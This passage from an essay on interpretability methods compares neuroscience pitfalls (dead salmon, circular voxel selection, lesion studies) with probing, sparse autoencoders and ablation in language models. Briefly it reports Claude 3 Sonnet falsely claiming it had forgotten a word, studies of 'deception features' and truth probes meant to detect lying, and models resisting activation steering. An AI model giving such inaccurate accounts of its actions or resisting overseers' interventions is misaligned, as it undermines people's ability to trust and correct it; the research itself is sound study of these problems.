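Prediction can still be useful. A lie detector that picked up nervousness would work wherever liars were nervous and honest people were calm. But it could misjudge a calm liar or a frightened witness, and people couldn't predict these errors from its accuracy on earlier cases.

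### Which patterns predict behaviour

One way to find out whether the brain uses a pattern is to compare it with people's behavior. In a 2007 experiment, people judged the shapes of objects while researchers decoded the shapes from two parts of the visual system. In the lateral occipital cortex, decoding worked when people answered correctly and failed when they made mistakes. In the earlier visual areas, decoding didn't depend on whether they were right. This suggests that their answers relied on the lateral occipital cortex.

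Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, mapped this difference. Fifteen people looked at 92 pictures of objects while doing an unrelated task in the scanner. At each voxel, the researchers trained a classifier on the small cluster of voxels around it, for instance to separate living things from other objects, and measured how far each picture's pattern lay from the classifier's boundary. If the brain decides using a similar boundary, pictures far from it should be easy to sort, so people should sort them quickly. To test this, the researchers had 50 other people sort the same pictures online as fast as they could.

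| Distinction | Voxels where a classifier could make it | Voxels where distance predicted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate pictures, none for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, none for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | None |

Classifiers could tell humans from animals at thousands of voxels, but the patterns at none of those voxels predicted how quickly people made the same distinction. In a second experiment with 118 pictures, a classifier could separate animate from inanimate pictures at 8,824 voxels, while distance predicted people's speed for animate pictures at 2,015 voxels.

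The brain might use the information even where the result was zero, since it could combine activity over larger areas or make decisions in a way that doesn't depend on distance from a boundary. The positive results might also arise without the brain using the information, for example if colourful objects are both easier to decode and quicker to recognise. Ritchie and colleagues add that activity in the primary visual cortex can predict whether someone sees an illusion, although that area probably doesn't represent the illusion itself. Grootswagers and colleagues say that settling the matter would take causal tests, such as disrupting the area with magnetic stimulation.

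### How researchers train a truth probe

To find out what a language model believes, researchers usually train a probe on statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and the same sentence with "China". The probe receives only the activations at one token in one layer, and researchers then test it on new statements. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to scanning people while they consider a claim and working out from the scan alone whether they believe it.

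Some critics say a language model can't have beliefs because its only task is to predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and keeping track of what is true helped them reproduce. A model might likewise keep track of truth because that helps it predict text.

Still, a probe can be highly accurate without reading beliefs. It might detect whether the city and the country often appear together, or whether the sentence sounds like an encyclopedia. The labels are also a problem, because they record what the researchers know. If a model mistakenly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, a belief probe should classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, but training on correct labels pushes it to classify the sentence as false. A probe that always matched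 the correct labels would therefore misidentify the model's beliefs wherever the model is mistaken.

### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy may also come from its own training. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, which test the probe, unlike the control tasks in brain scans. In a version for truth probes, researchers would toss a coin for each city, give every statement about that city the resulting label, and train a probe to predict the labels for new statements about the same cities. Nothing would lead the network to encode the coin tosses, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which city got which label.

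If a probe scored, to use invented numbers, 95% on truth and 90% on labels assigned by coin toss, most of its success with truth could come from memorising cities. If the coin-toss score were only 55%, most of the information would have to come from the network. More flexible probes memorise more easily, which is one reason to prefer linear ones.

Jochen Laubrock, a psychologist, used a simpler check of the same kind in *Represented but misread* (2026). The study covers six open language models, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one part, probes classified German texts as written by people or by AI. On short chat messages, the typical probe scored an AI message higher than a human one 83% of the time. When Laubrock shuffled the labels, this fell to 50%, so memorisation didn't explain the original result.

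But a classifier based only on which words and pairs of words each message contained reached 89%. Another, using the numbers that represent each token before the network processes it, reached 85%. Like the signals leaving the eye, the text already contained the information. A probe that passes a control task shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the network computed it or uses it.

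### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation should meet before researchers treat it as a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy:** it should generally be right about things the model can be expected to know.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic, for example by not marking both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** the same representation should work across subjects and kinds of sentence.
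- **Use:** the model should rely on it when working out what to output.

Laubrock's experiments with negated statements come close to testing all four. The statements were like "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true, and "The city of Bokaro is not in India", which is false. Laubrock trained one probe on these negated statements and another on the simple versions without "not", and also asked each model whether the statements were true. The table shows two of the models before and after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. Each figure is the chance that a true negated statement scores higher than a false one. (Laubrock reports a measure called *d*′, which converts to this chance as Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.)

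| | OLMo 2, before | OLMo 2, after | Apertus, before | Apertus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Probe trained on simple statements | 18% | 69% | 16% | 98% |
| The model's own answers | 71% | 99% | 27% | ~100% |

The probe trained on negated statements easily meets the accuracy condition. But before fine-tuning it does badly on use, because the models' answers don't follow the probe's output. Apertus usually rates the false statement as more likely to be true.

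Before fine-tuning, the probe trained on simple statements fails on coherence and uniformity. It tends to score "Bokaro is not in India" above "Bokaro is not in China", as if "not" were missing. Laubrock suggests that the probe detects whether the city and the country belong together. After fine-tuning, it works well in Apertus but is still far from reliable in OLMo 2, and the statements tested are only about geography.

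The more accurate probe didn't necessarily reveal what Apertus believed before fine-tuning. The model's answers looked more like the output of the other probe, which ignored "not", though Laubrock didn't test whether they matched it statement by statement. If they did, the less accurate probe would be more likely to be reading something the model used, and perhaps neither probe's output should be called a "belief".

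Laubrock reports that Orgad and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap, with probes recovering whether a model's answers were correct better than the answers themselves did. Villuri and colleagues (2026) attribute such gaps mainly to a badly placed threshold, as when a model answers "false" too readily. Both models in the table answered "false" almost every time before fine-tuning. But a bad threshold applies equally to every statement, so it can't explain why Apertus rated false statements above true ones.

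These results are a problem for plans to detect lying by comparing a truth probe's output with a model's answers. Before fine-tuning, Apertus would have appeared to lie often, because the probe classified statements such as "Bokaro is not in China" as true while the model answered "false". A simpler explanation is that the model failed to use information present in its activations.

### When a model learns to use what it represents

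The models did even worse when Laubrock asked them whether a person or an AI had written a text. After post-training, one version of Qwen rated AI-written newspaper articles as more likely to be AI-written than human-written ones only 18% of the time, although probes on the models' activations typically reached 97%. On average across the six models, post-training made these answers worse.

Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2. The model's accuracy rose from about chance to 94% on newspaper articles from another source, but fell to 34% on the chat messages, although a probe trained on chat messages worked about as well as before.

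The features that mark AI writing in news seem to mark human writing in chat messages. A probe that Laubrock trained on news, using the model before fine-tuning, also got the chat messages backwards. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers to individual messages, compared with 0.04 when the fine-tuning labels were random. The model seems to have learned to rely on something close to what the news probe detected, even where that gave the wrong answer.

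If a probe and a model make the same mistakes, that is better evidence that the model uses the decoded information than if they get the same answers right, because both can be right for unrelated reasons. Grootswagers and colleagues' comparison with reaction times works on a similar principle. Word counts from the news articles also predicted the fine-tuned model's answers, but less well than the probe's scores did, and they added little once Laubrock took those scores into account.

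### Following the information to the output

With full access to a model, researchers can go beyond correlations and trace how information reaches an answer. Laubrock used a method called activation patching, running the same prompt through versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning, then copying activations from one version into the other at chosen tokens and layers. If copying some activations transfers the improvement in the answers, those activations must contain the difference between the two versions.

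For the negated statements, Laubrock copied activations from the newer versions into the older ones at the tokens *after* the statement, which contained only an instruction to answer with one word and the cue "Answer:". Copying them halfway through the network repaired the older versions completely. Copying in the other direction removed most or all of the repair from the newer versions.

In earlier layers, copying only the activations for the statement itself transferred up to 82% of the improvement in OLMo 2, but at most 23% in Apertus. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encoded a negated statement, whereas in Apertus it had mostly changed how the model used the statement at later tokens. "Represented but misread" therefore describes Apertus better than OLMo 2, although the truth probes gave nearly perfect scores in both.

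Copying the activations at tokens after a statement shows where the difference is at that point in the processing, but not which computation produced it, because those tokens have already gathered information from the statement in earlier layers. Even with this limit, patching allows a test that brain researchers can't run, since nobody can copy a pattern of activity from one person's brain into another's and see whether the second person's answer changes. Removing a direction by ablation is another way to test whether the model uses the information.

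Laubrock's tests also cover only one kind of use, a one-word answer to a direct question. A person who believes Bokaro is in India will expect to pay for lunch there in rupees. If researchers copied the activations that represent "Bokaro is in China" into a model, and the model then recommended bringing yuan, they would have better grounds for calling the representation a belief.

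## False positives in brain scans and in untrained networks

All the inferences so far start from a finding that something was active or that a classifier could decode it, and that finding can be wrong. Between 2009 and 2020, neuroscientists found several ways that ordinary analyses of brain scans could produce apparent results from noise or arbitrary choices. Researchers have since run similar checks on language models, including untrained models with random weights.

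### Thousands of tests on a dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented a conference poster titled *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. When they subtracted the signal during rest from the signal during the photographs, they found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity.

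The cause was the number of tests. The software tested 8,064 voxels separately at a threshold of *p* < 0.001, which a voxel with no real response passes by chance one time in 1,000, so chance alone should produce about eight false positives. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^8064, or 99.97%. Bennett and colleagues found 16, which is not very surprising because their software had blended each voxel with its neighbours to reduce noise, so one random fluctuation could push several voxels over the threshold together.

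The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false positive by the number of tests. The table shows the threshold each test must pass to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. The last row is for the largest sparse autoencoder in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

| Search | Tests | False hits expected at *p* < 0.001 | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The salmon | 8,064 | 8 | 1 in 160,000 |
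| A typical fMRI volume | 130,000 | 130 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| Features in a large dictionary | 34 million | 34,000 | 1 in 680 million |

The Bonferroni correction is too strict for brain scans because neighbouring voxels are not independent. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict methods. The first, like Bonferroni, limits the chance of any false positive, but it allows for the smoothness of the image. The second limits the expected share of positives that are false. No active voxels remained in the salmon with either method, even with the limits relaxed to 25%.

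In the longer paper that followed the salmon poster, Bennett and colleagues counted fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008 and found that between 60% and 75% had corrected for multiple tests, depending on the journal. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 in which 41% reported no formal correction. An uncorrected result may still be true, but readers can't tell which of the reported voxels passed the threshold by chance. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a Scientific American blogger credited it with changing how researchers think about correction.

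### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Correcting for the number of tests helps establish that an effect exists, but not how large it is. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that many published effects were too large to be believable. For example, the 2003 study of social exclusion from the dispute over pain reported a correlation of 0.88 between 13 people's distress and activity in the anterior cingulate.

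Measurement error limits how high such a correlation should be. If repeated measurements of a trait correlate at 0.8, and repeated scans at 0.7, even a perfect relationship between the trait and the brain activity should produce an observed correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.75. Vul and colleagues found 55 articles with correlations of this kind, many of them above the limit, and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 who answered, 28 said they had correlated every voxel with the trait, kept the voxels with high correlations, and then used the same data to report the correlation for just those voxels.

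This procedure can produce a strong correlation from random data. Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 people, 10,000 voxels of pure noise and a random trait, and kept the voxels that correlated positively with the trait at *p* < 0.01. With 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.7 to pass. Averaging the selected voxels raises the correlation further, because their separate noise cancels out while their chance match with the trait remains.

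The bias can also create a false difference between groups. In one study of jealousy, researchers picked a spot in the insula because its activity correlated with jealousy in men. The correlation at that spot was 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. Random data could have produced the same contrast when the spot was chosen this way, so the result doesn't show that the sexes used different brain regions.

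The remedy is to choose the voxels with one half of the data and measure the correlation with the other. Vul and colleagues urged researchers to redo their analyses this way. In a commentary published alongside the paper, Nichols and Poline (2009) called its argument overstated and said that the demand to retract or restate results cast unfair suspicion on sound methods. They have a point, since a relationship probably does exist if researchers selected the voxels with a properly corrected test, though its reported size means little.

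Researchers can make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose someone looks for a deception neuron in a model with 2 million neurons, using 10 deceptive and 10 honest prompts. If each neuron were above or below its usual level with equal chance on each prompt, about one in a million (2²⁰) would be above it on all the deceptive prompts and below it on all the honest ones. So about two neurons would look like perfect deception detectors by luck. Testing them on 20 new prompts takes seconds and would almost certainly rule them out.

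### A faulty correction

Vul and colleagues also doubted some of the corrections in these papers. In the most common kind, researchers set a looser threshold for each voxel instead of a very strict one, and looked for clusters of adjacent voxels too large to be accidental. To choose the minimum cluster size, they needed to know how noise in one voxel relates to noise in its neighbours.

In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested three widely used software packages on scans of people who were resting. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, using invented timings, so nearly every "task activation" had to be false. The software should have reported at least one activation in 5% of their roughly 3 million group analyses. It did so less often than that when testing individual voxels, but up to 70% of the time when testing clusters.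 The software was built on the assumption that the similarity between neighbouring voxels fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve, which is not true of real scans.

The paper originally said that the results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, a number that made headlines. Eklund and colleagues soon asked to change the wording to "a number of fMRI studies" and to say that the problem mainly affected weakly significant results. The journal at first declined, according to Discover (2016), so Nichols posted the correction elsewhere. Other specialists replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only when researchers set a low threshold for forming clusters, and that statisticians already knew this. Both sides agree that tests on single voxels worked. Studies with strong effects or strict thresholds were therefore much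 safer than the headlines suggested.

The resting scans were a better check than the salmon in one respect, because they contained realistic noise from the breathing, pulse and drifting attention of living people. Only the task was missing. Researchers call a system like this a null model if they know it lacks the mechanism they are looking for and analyse it with the same method they use on the system they are studying.

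### Seventy teams and one dataset

Even sound methods can give different results. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team used its normal methods to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions, and answered yes or no to each.

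No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result, and on three others only about 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader's impression of the evidence would have depended heavily on which team published it. On average across the nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where 50% would be an even split.

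The teams' brain maps were more alike than their answers. Before the teams applied their thresholds, most of the maps for each hypothesis were strongly correlated, and combining them revealed activity supported by the teams' results as a whole. Much of the disagreement therefore came from turning similar maps into a yes or a no. Different thresholds were only part of the cause, because the answers still varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold and region boundaries to every map. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others, in four cases because their statistical model confused the response to a larger gain with the response to the task in general.

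Researchers also underestimated the problem. Before the results came out, other neuroscientists bet on what share of teams would answer yes. Their bets implied an average of 69%, but the actual average was less than a third.

Five years later, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 typical analyses on data from 1,080 people for *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, and still described the causes of this variation as an open question. Others have worked on combining many analyses of one dataset into a single test. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* presents one such method. It assumes that all the analyses are correct, but the reversed maps show that this assumption is not always safe.

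### A random network and 300 film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), since revised, argues that research on language models now has the same kind of problem. Its demonstration uses BERT, the early language model in which researchers found the interpretability illusion. The weights were random, so this BERT had learned nothing about language. The team gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged each sentence's activations.

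They then ran two standard analyses. In the first, they found the main ways the activations varied in each layer and correlated each with whether the review was positive. Several of these correlations passed *p* < 0.05. This closely resembles the salmon study, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests and expected the results to disappear if they did. In the second, they trained a simple probe on each layer, and it classified sentences outside its training data better than chance.

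The probe's success is harder to dismiss than the salmon's apparent brain activity, because a random network still receives the words, while a dead salmon takes in nothing from a photograph. The network turns "awful" into an arbitrary list of numbers, but the list is much the same each time, so a probe can learn which numbers go with bad reviews. The probe would keep working on thousands of new sentences, and correcting for multiple tests would not remove the result. The activations do contain information about the review, but it would be a false positive to conclude that the network had *learned* to recognise sentiment.

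*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on luck, such as which sentences or random starting values the researchers used, or how many tests they ran. The salmon and the selected voxels belong here.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the kind considered fits badly. For example, researchers might look for a single direction when the network stores the information in a more complicated way.
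- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between the measurement and the claim:** researchers measure one thing and report another, such as treating decodable sentiment as evidence that a network computes it.

The random BERT example has both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and comparison with a null model can deal with much of the mismatch.

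### Interpretable features without training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used models from Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. One set of copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

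For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 features and had a large Llama model write a label for each. They then took passages of text, marked some tokens that activated the feature and some that did not, and asked the model to use the label to tell which markings were correct. In many cases, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

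As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that "coffee", for example, never had the same numbers twice. The scores fell to nearly chance, so the scoring method seems to respond to structure in the text.

A simplified case shows how that structure could survive a random network. If an activation *x* is a sum of a few directions, one for each word or topic present, then *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists what is present and *D* is the table of directions. A layer that only multiplies by random weights *W* produces *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The list *z* is unchanged and each item has a new direction, so a sparse autoencoder can find the items again. Real layers do more than multiply, but Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that random layers may even make such structure easier to extract. They leave open how much this explains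 their main result.

A feature labelled "afraid" in a random network could therefore reliably indicate that the text contains the word "afraid". It might have a high Bayes factor, pass a test on new passages and not respond to the word "angry". Nobody would conclude from this that the network was afraid. These results are evidence only about the text, so the same results from a trained model can't show what state the model is in either.

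But as Heap and colleagues note, the finding does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless. They measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few, while in trained networks they responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect of abstract concepts. The label scores did not reflect this difference. A fear feature that responds to shaking hands and footsteps on the stairs, with no word for fear in the passage, would be much harder to explain as structure left over from the input.

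The results also depend on the model and the data. Label scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier research had found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to a single word that a random network could pass along.

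### Comparing a result with a null model

The fix for these problems is fairly simple, and it starts with choosing a null model based on what researchers want to rule out. The control tasks for probes in the previous section are one version of this fix. Neuroscientists can seldom apply it so directly.

| Null model | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | The text and the network's design are enough |
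| Random layers with trained embeddings | The information was already in the embeddings |
| One layer with random weights | That layer's training made no difference |
| A copy saved earlier in training | The model had the property before the later training |
| Shuffled labels | The probe would fit any labels equally well |

Researchers then run the whole analysis again on the null model, including any search for the best layer or feature. If they tried 40 layers on the trained model and reported the best, they have to do the same with the random one. Otherwise they repeat the mistake of selecting voxels and measuring them on the same data.

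The null needs several random versions, because one might be unusual. If *B* is the number of versions and *k* is how many of them do at least as well as the real model, then

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random versions, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so 20 are enough for the usual standard.

The last step is to compare the sizes of the effects. Suppose, in an invented example, that a probe identifies frightening passages 86% of the time in a trained model and 78% of the time, on average, in random versions of it. The probe's accuracy in the trained model is 36 percentage points above chance, but only the 8-point gain over the random versions is evidence of anything the model learned. If the probe reaches 85% in a copy from before post-training, turning the model into an assistant added at most one point.

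Comparing a trained network with random versions of it can change a conclusion a great deal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a test on BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random versions of the network. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend. When probes were trained to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on the middle layers beat probes on the random networks.

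They also tested a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. In a small Pythia model, probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. By the last layers, the difference was about 25 times the typical variation between random versions, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance. The trained layers had learned something about geography, but much less than comparing the probes with guessing would suggest.

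A layer can contain information even if it fails to beat a null model. The other layers of BERT still contain information about parts of speech, because most of it comes from the input words and random layers do not destroy it. Beating a network with random weights shows only that training mattered. A feature that learned to respond to horror stories would pass this test as easily as one that represented fear.

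### When several explanations fit

Even with more data and better nulls, researchers can't always choose between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model used to answer a chosen set of questions about the network, and measures its average error on them. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. If two or more tie for the lowest, it is non-identifiable, and collecting more answers to the same questions won't break the tie.

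One cause is underspecification, which means that many combinations of activations can predict the same labels. It mainly affects methods that predict from activations, such as probes. For example, Laubrock's two truth probes could both have worked on simple statements about cities, even though one ignored "not". Researchers can reduce underspecification by limiting the explanations they allow, such as by using only simple probes, but a simple explanation isn't always the right one.

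Overdetermination occurs when a network has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network. Suppose a model has two units, A and B, that both become active when a request is harmful, and either is enough to make it refuse. The table shows what each of three possible explanations predicts.

| | Harmless request | Harmful request | Harmless request, A forced on | Harmless request, B forced on |
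|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Only A causes refusals | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Only B causes refusals | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Either can cause them | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

All three explanations score perfectly in the first two columns, even after a million requests. Preferring the simplest explanation eliminates the correct one and leaves the other two tied. Forcing each unit on separately shows which explanation is correct. The right experiment is obvious in a small example, but in a large network the alternative pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

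### Which of these problems full access solves

A researcher with full access to a language model can't mistake sensor noise for a response, because the same input gives the same activations. They can also avoid small samples, since new text is easy to get. They can build a null model in a few lines of code, whereas brain imaging researchers used scans of a dead fish or of people resting.

Full access to a model gives researchers more analyses to choose from. Someone who tries 32 layers, three ways of selecting tokens, four collections of text and five prompts has 1,920 possible analyses. If there is nothing to find, about 96 of them will still pass *p* < 0.05. These choices matter, since Maheswaran and Desarkar got different results with different prompts. Researchers can commit to one analysis beforehand, or they can run all the reasonable ones and publish how much the results vary. Running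 them all takes far less work with a model than it did with 70 teams, but researchers still have to decide which analyses are reasonable.

Reading every number in a network does not guarantee a single explanation of it either. Someone who recorded A and B on every request would see that the two units always matched, and could truthfully report that the model refuses whenever A is active. They would have to change A to find out whether it causes the refusals.

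## What interventions prove about a label

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the requests that activate a feature labelled "fear" and only 5% of the others. The feature may cause the refusals. Or any mention of weapons may activate the feature and separately trigger refusals through another part of the network. A researcher can test this by taking harmless requests and forcing the feature on while leaving everything else alone. If the model still refuses only 5% of them, the feature probably doesn't cause the refusals. If it now refuses 60%, the feature can cause refusals.

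Statisticians write the observed rate as P(refusal | Z) and the rate after forcing the feature on as P(refusal | do(Z)). The second is better evidence of a cause because the researcher controls when the feature is active, instead of leaving it to depend on the text. Getting such evidence in medicine takes a randomised trial with many patients, but a researcher can run the same request through a language model twice, with and without the change, and attribute any difference to the change.

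But the feature might represent fear, detect danger in the text, or simply trigger refusals. Refusals should rise in all three cases, so the Bayes factor between any two of these labels is close to 1. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the feature affects refusals, but almost no evidence about which label is correct.

### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, such as comparing two numbers or detecting a threat. To identify the role, they recommend stating the proposed operation, then working out where and when a change should have an effect and which later activations should and should not change.

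For the "fear" feature, this means measuring more than refusals. If the feature detects danger, forcing it on should also make the model rate a pancake recipe as more dangerous. If it only triggers refusals, the rating should stay the same. If it works like fear in people, the model should also become more cautious when choosing between gambles unrelated to harmful requests.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes two features with different labels that had the same effect. A user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and the model claimed that it had, although it can't delete text from a conversation. When the researchers strongly activated a feature for internal conflict, the model revealed the word and said it couldn't forget. Activating a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Someone who had tried only one of these features could easily have thought the result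 confirmed its label.

Researchers sometimes name features directly from their effects. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) counted a reply as non-deceptive if the model revealed a secret key and deceptive if it did not. It then changed one feature at a time by five times its original activation, up or down, and labelled the 112 features that switched a reply's category "deception features". But a model can also fail to reveal a key because it refuses, changes the subject or writes nonsense, so a feature for any of these could qualify.

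Knowing where something happens in a model may not be enough to change it as intended. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) discusses work on how a GPT model recalls facts. Researchers had located middle layers that carried factual information, but intervening on those layers did not necessarily edit the facts effectively. Vilas and colleagues suggest that earlier work had misidentified what the layers do, because nobody had spelled out the steps by which the model produces its answer.

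### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 chip. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. Other people had photographed it and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or switches, were connected. This let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip, record every transistor and change any of them.

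They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They "lesioned" a transistor by forcing it to stay on, and counted a game as lost if the chip then failed to draw the game's first frame. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,560 stopped all three games when lesioned, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The rest, a little under half, had no effect on any game.

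By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of those 186 transistors are "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and presumably one game needed a particular operation before its first frame and the other two didn't. The label was wrong even though the lesion results were causal, exactly repeatable and covered the whole chip. The study also compared only three games. With a fourth, some of the 186 would probably have mattered for that game too.

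Recording the transistors produced similar mistakes. Some switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. So a part can respond selectively to something, and interfering with that part can disrupt a behaviour, even if the part doesn't have the function that either result suggests.

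A chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain or a language model. It has only one type of transistor, engineers designed it, and many of its parts are individually vital. Jonas and Kording say their lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, for example by making it repeat a single calculation. Researchers can come closer to this with a language model by writing prompts that differ in a single step. Electrical engineering students do learn how the chip works, but they start with concepts such as registers and adders, so they know what to look for.

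### How the remaining parts react

Removing a part also changes the input to other parts. In zebra finches, according to Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but after a permanent lesion the birds sing poorly for a while and then recover. The region therefore looks essential in the first case but dispensable in the second. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to downstream circuits, which sudden silencing also disrupts. Recovery doesn't prove that the region did nothing before the lesion, because other circuits may have taken over its function.

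Other songbird experiments show that song can recover after its circuit is damaged. In *The Song Must Go On*, researchers cut all the way through HVC, another song region, on both sides of the brain in five zebra finches. The birds' songs were slower and distorted on the first day but returned to normal within days. When other researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that the birds eventually sang much as before, although some HVC activity was still abnormal.

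Two parts can also be backups for each other from the start, like the two units that could each make a model refuse. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion methods, describes two brain regions in monkeys that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying one causes only temporary problems, while destroying both causes lasting ones. Hu and colleagues describe a similar test in mice preparing to move. After researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the time the mice were due to move.

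A language model can compensate for damage within a single pass, but it can't recover over several days, because its weights don't change while someone is using it. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Later parts of the network made up for some of the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs.

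Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the correct next token. When a researcher removes it, a later head adds 2 more than before, so the score falls by only 1. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the first head had contributed 1 instead of 3. With full access to the model, the researcher can repeat the removal while holding all later heads at their original activations. The score then falls by 3, and the difference between the two results measures how much the later head compensated.

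Ablation can also make a part look *more* important than it is. Setting a unit to zero may give later layers a combination of activations they never received in training, much as suddenly silencing part of a bird's brain deprives other circuits of their usual input. Replacing the unit's activation with its average, or with its value on another ordinary prompt, usually disturbs the model less. If the effect appears only when the unit is set to zero, it probably comes more from the disturbance than from the loss of the unit's information.

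Compensation can show up in the text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that begin an answer under steering and then correct themselves partway through. Without steering, they never corrected themselves this way in about 2,500 trials per model. A steered model's reply therefore reflects both the added direction and the model's response to the disruption, and a researcher who scored only the final sentence might conclude that the feature did nothing.

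### Removing equal amounts

Any large enough disturbance will change what a model does, so researchers need to check whether a different disturbance would have had the same effect. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises this problem for methods that suppress features to stop a model from leaking personal information. A model too disrupted to write proper sentences will reveal few email addresses, so the paper uses random controls that leave the text about as coherent as suppressing the chosen features does. It also cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that random features could do about as well as those of trained sparse autoencoders, even for editing a model's behaviour.

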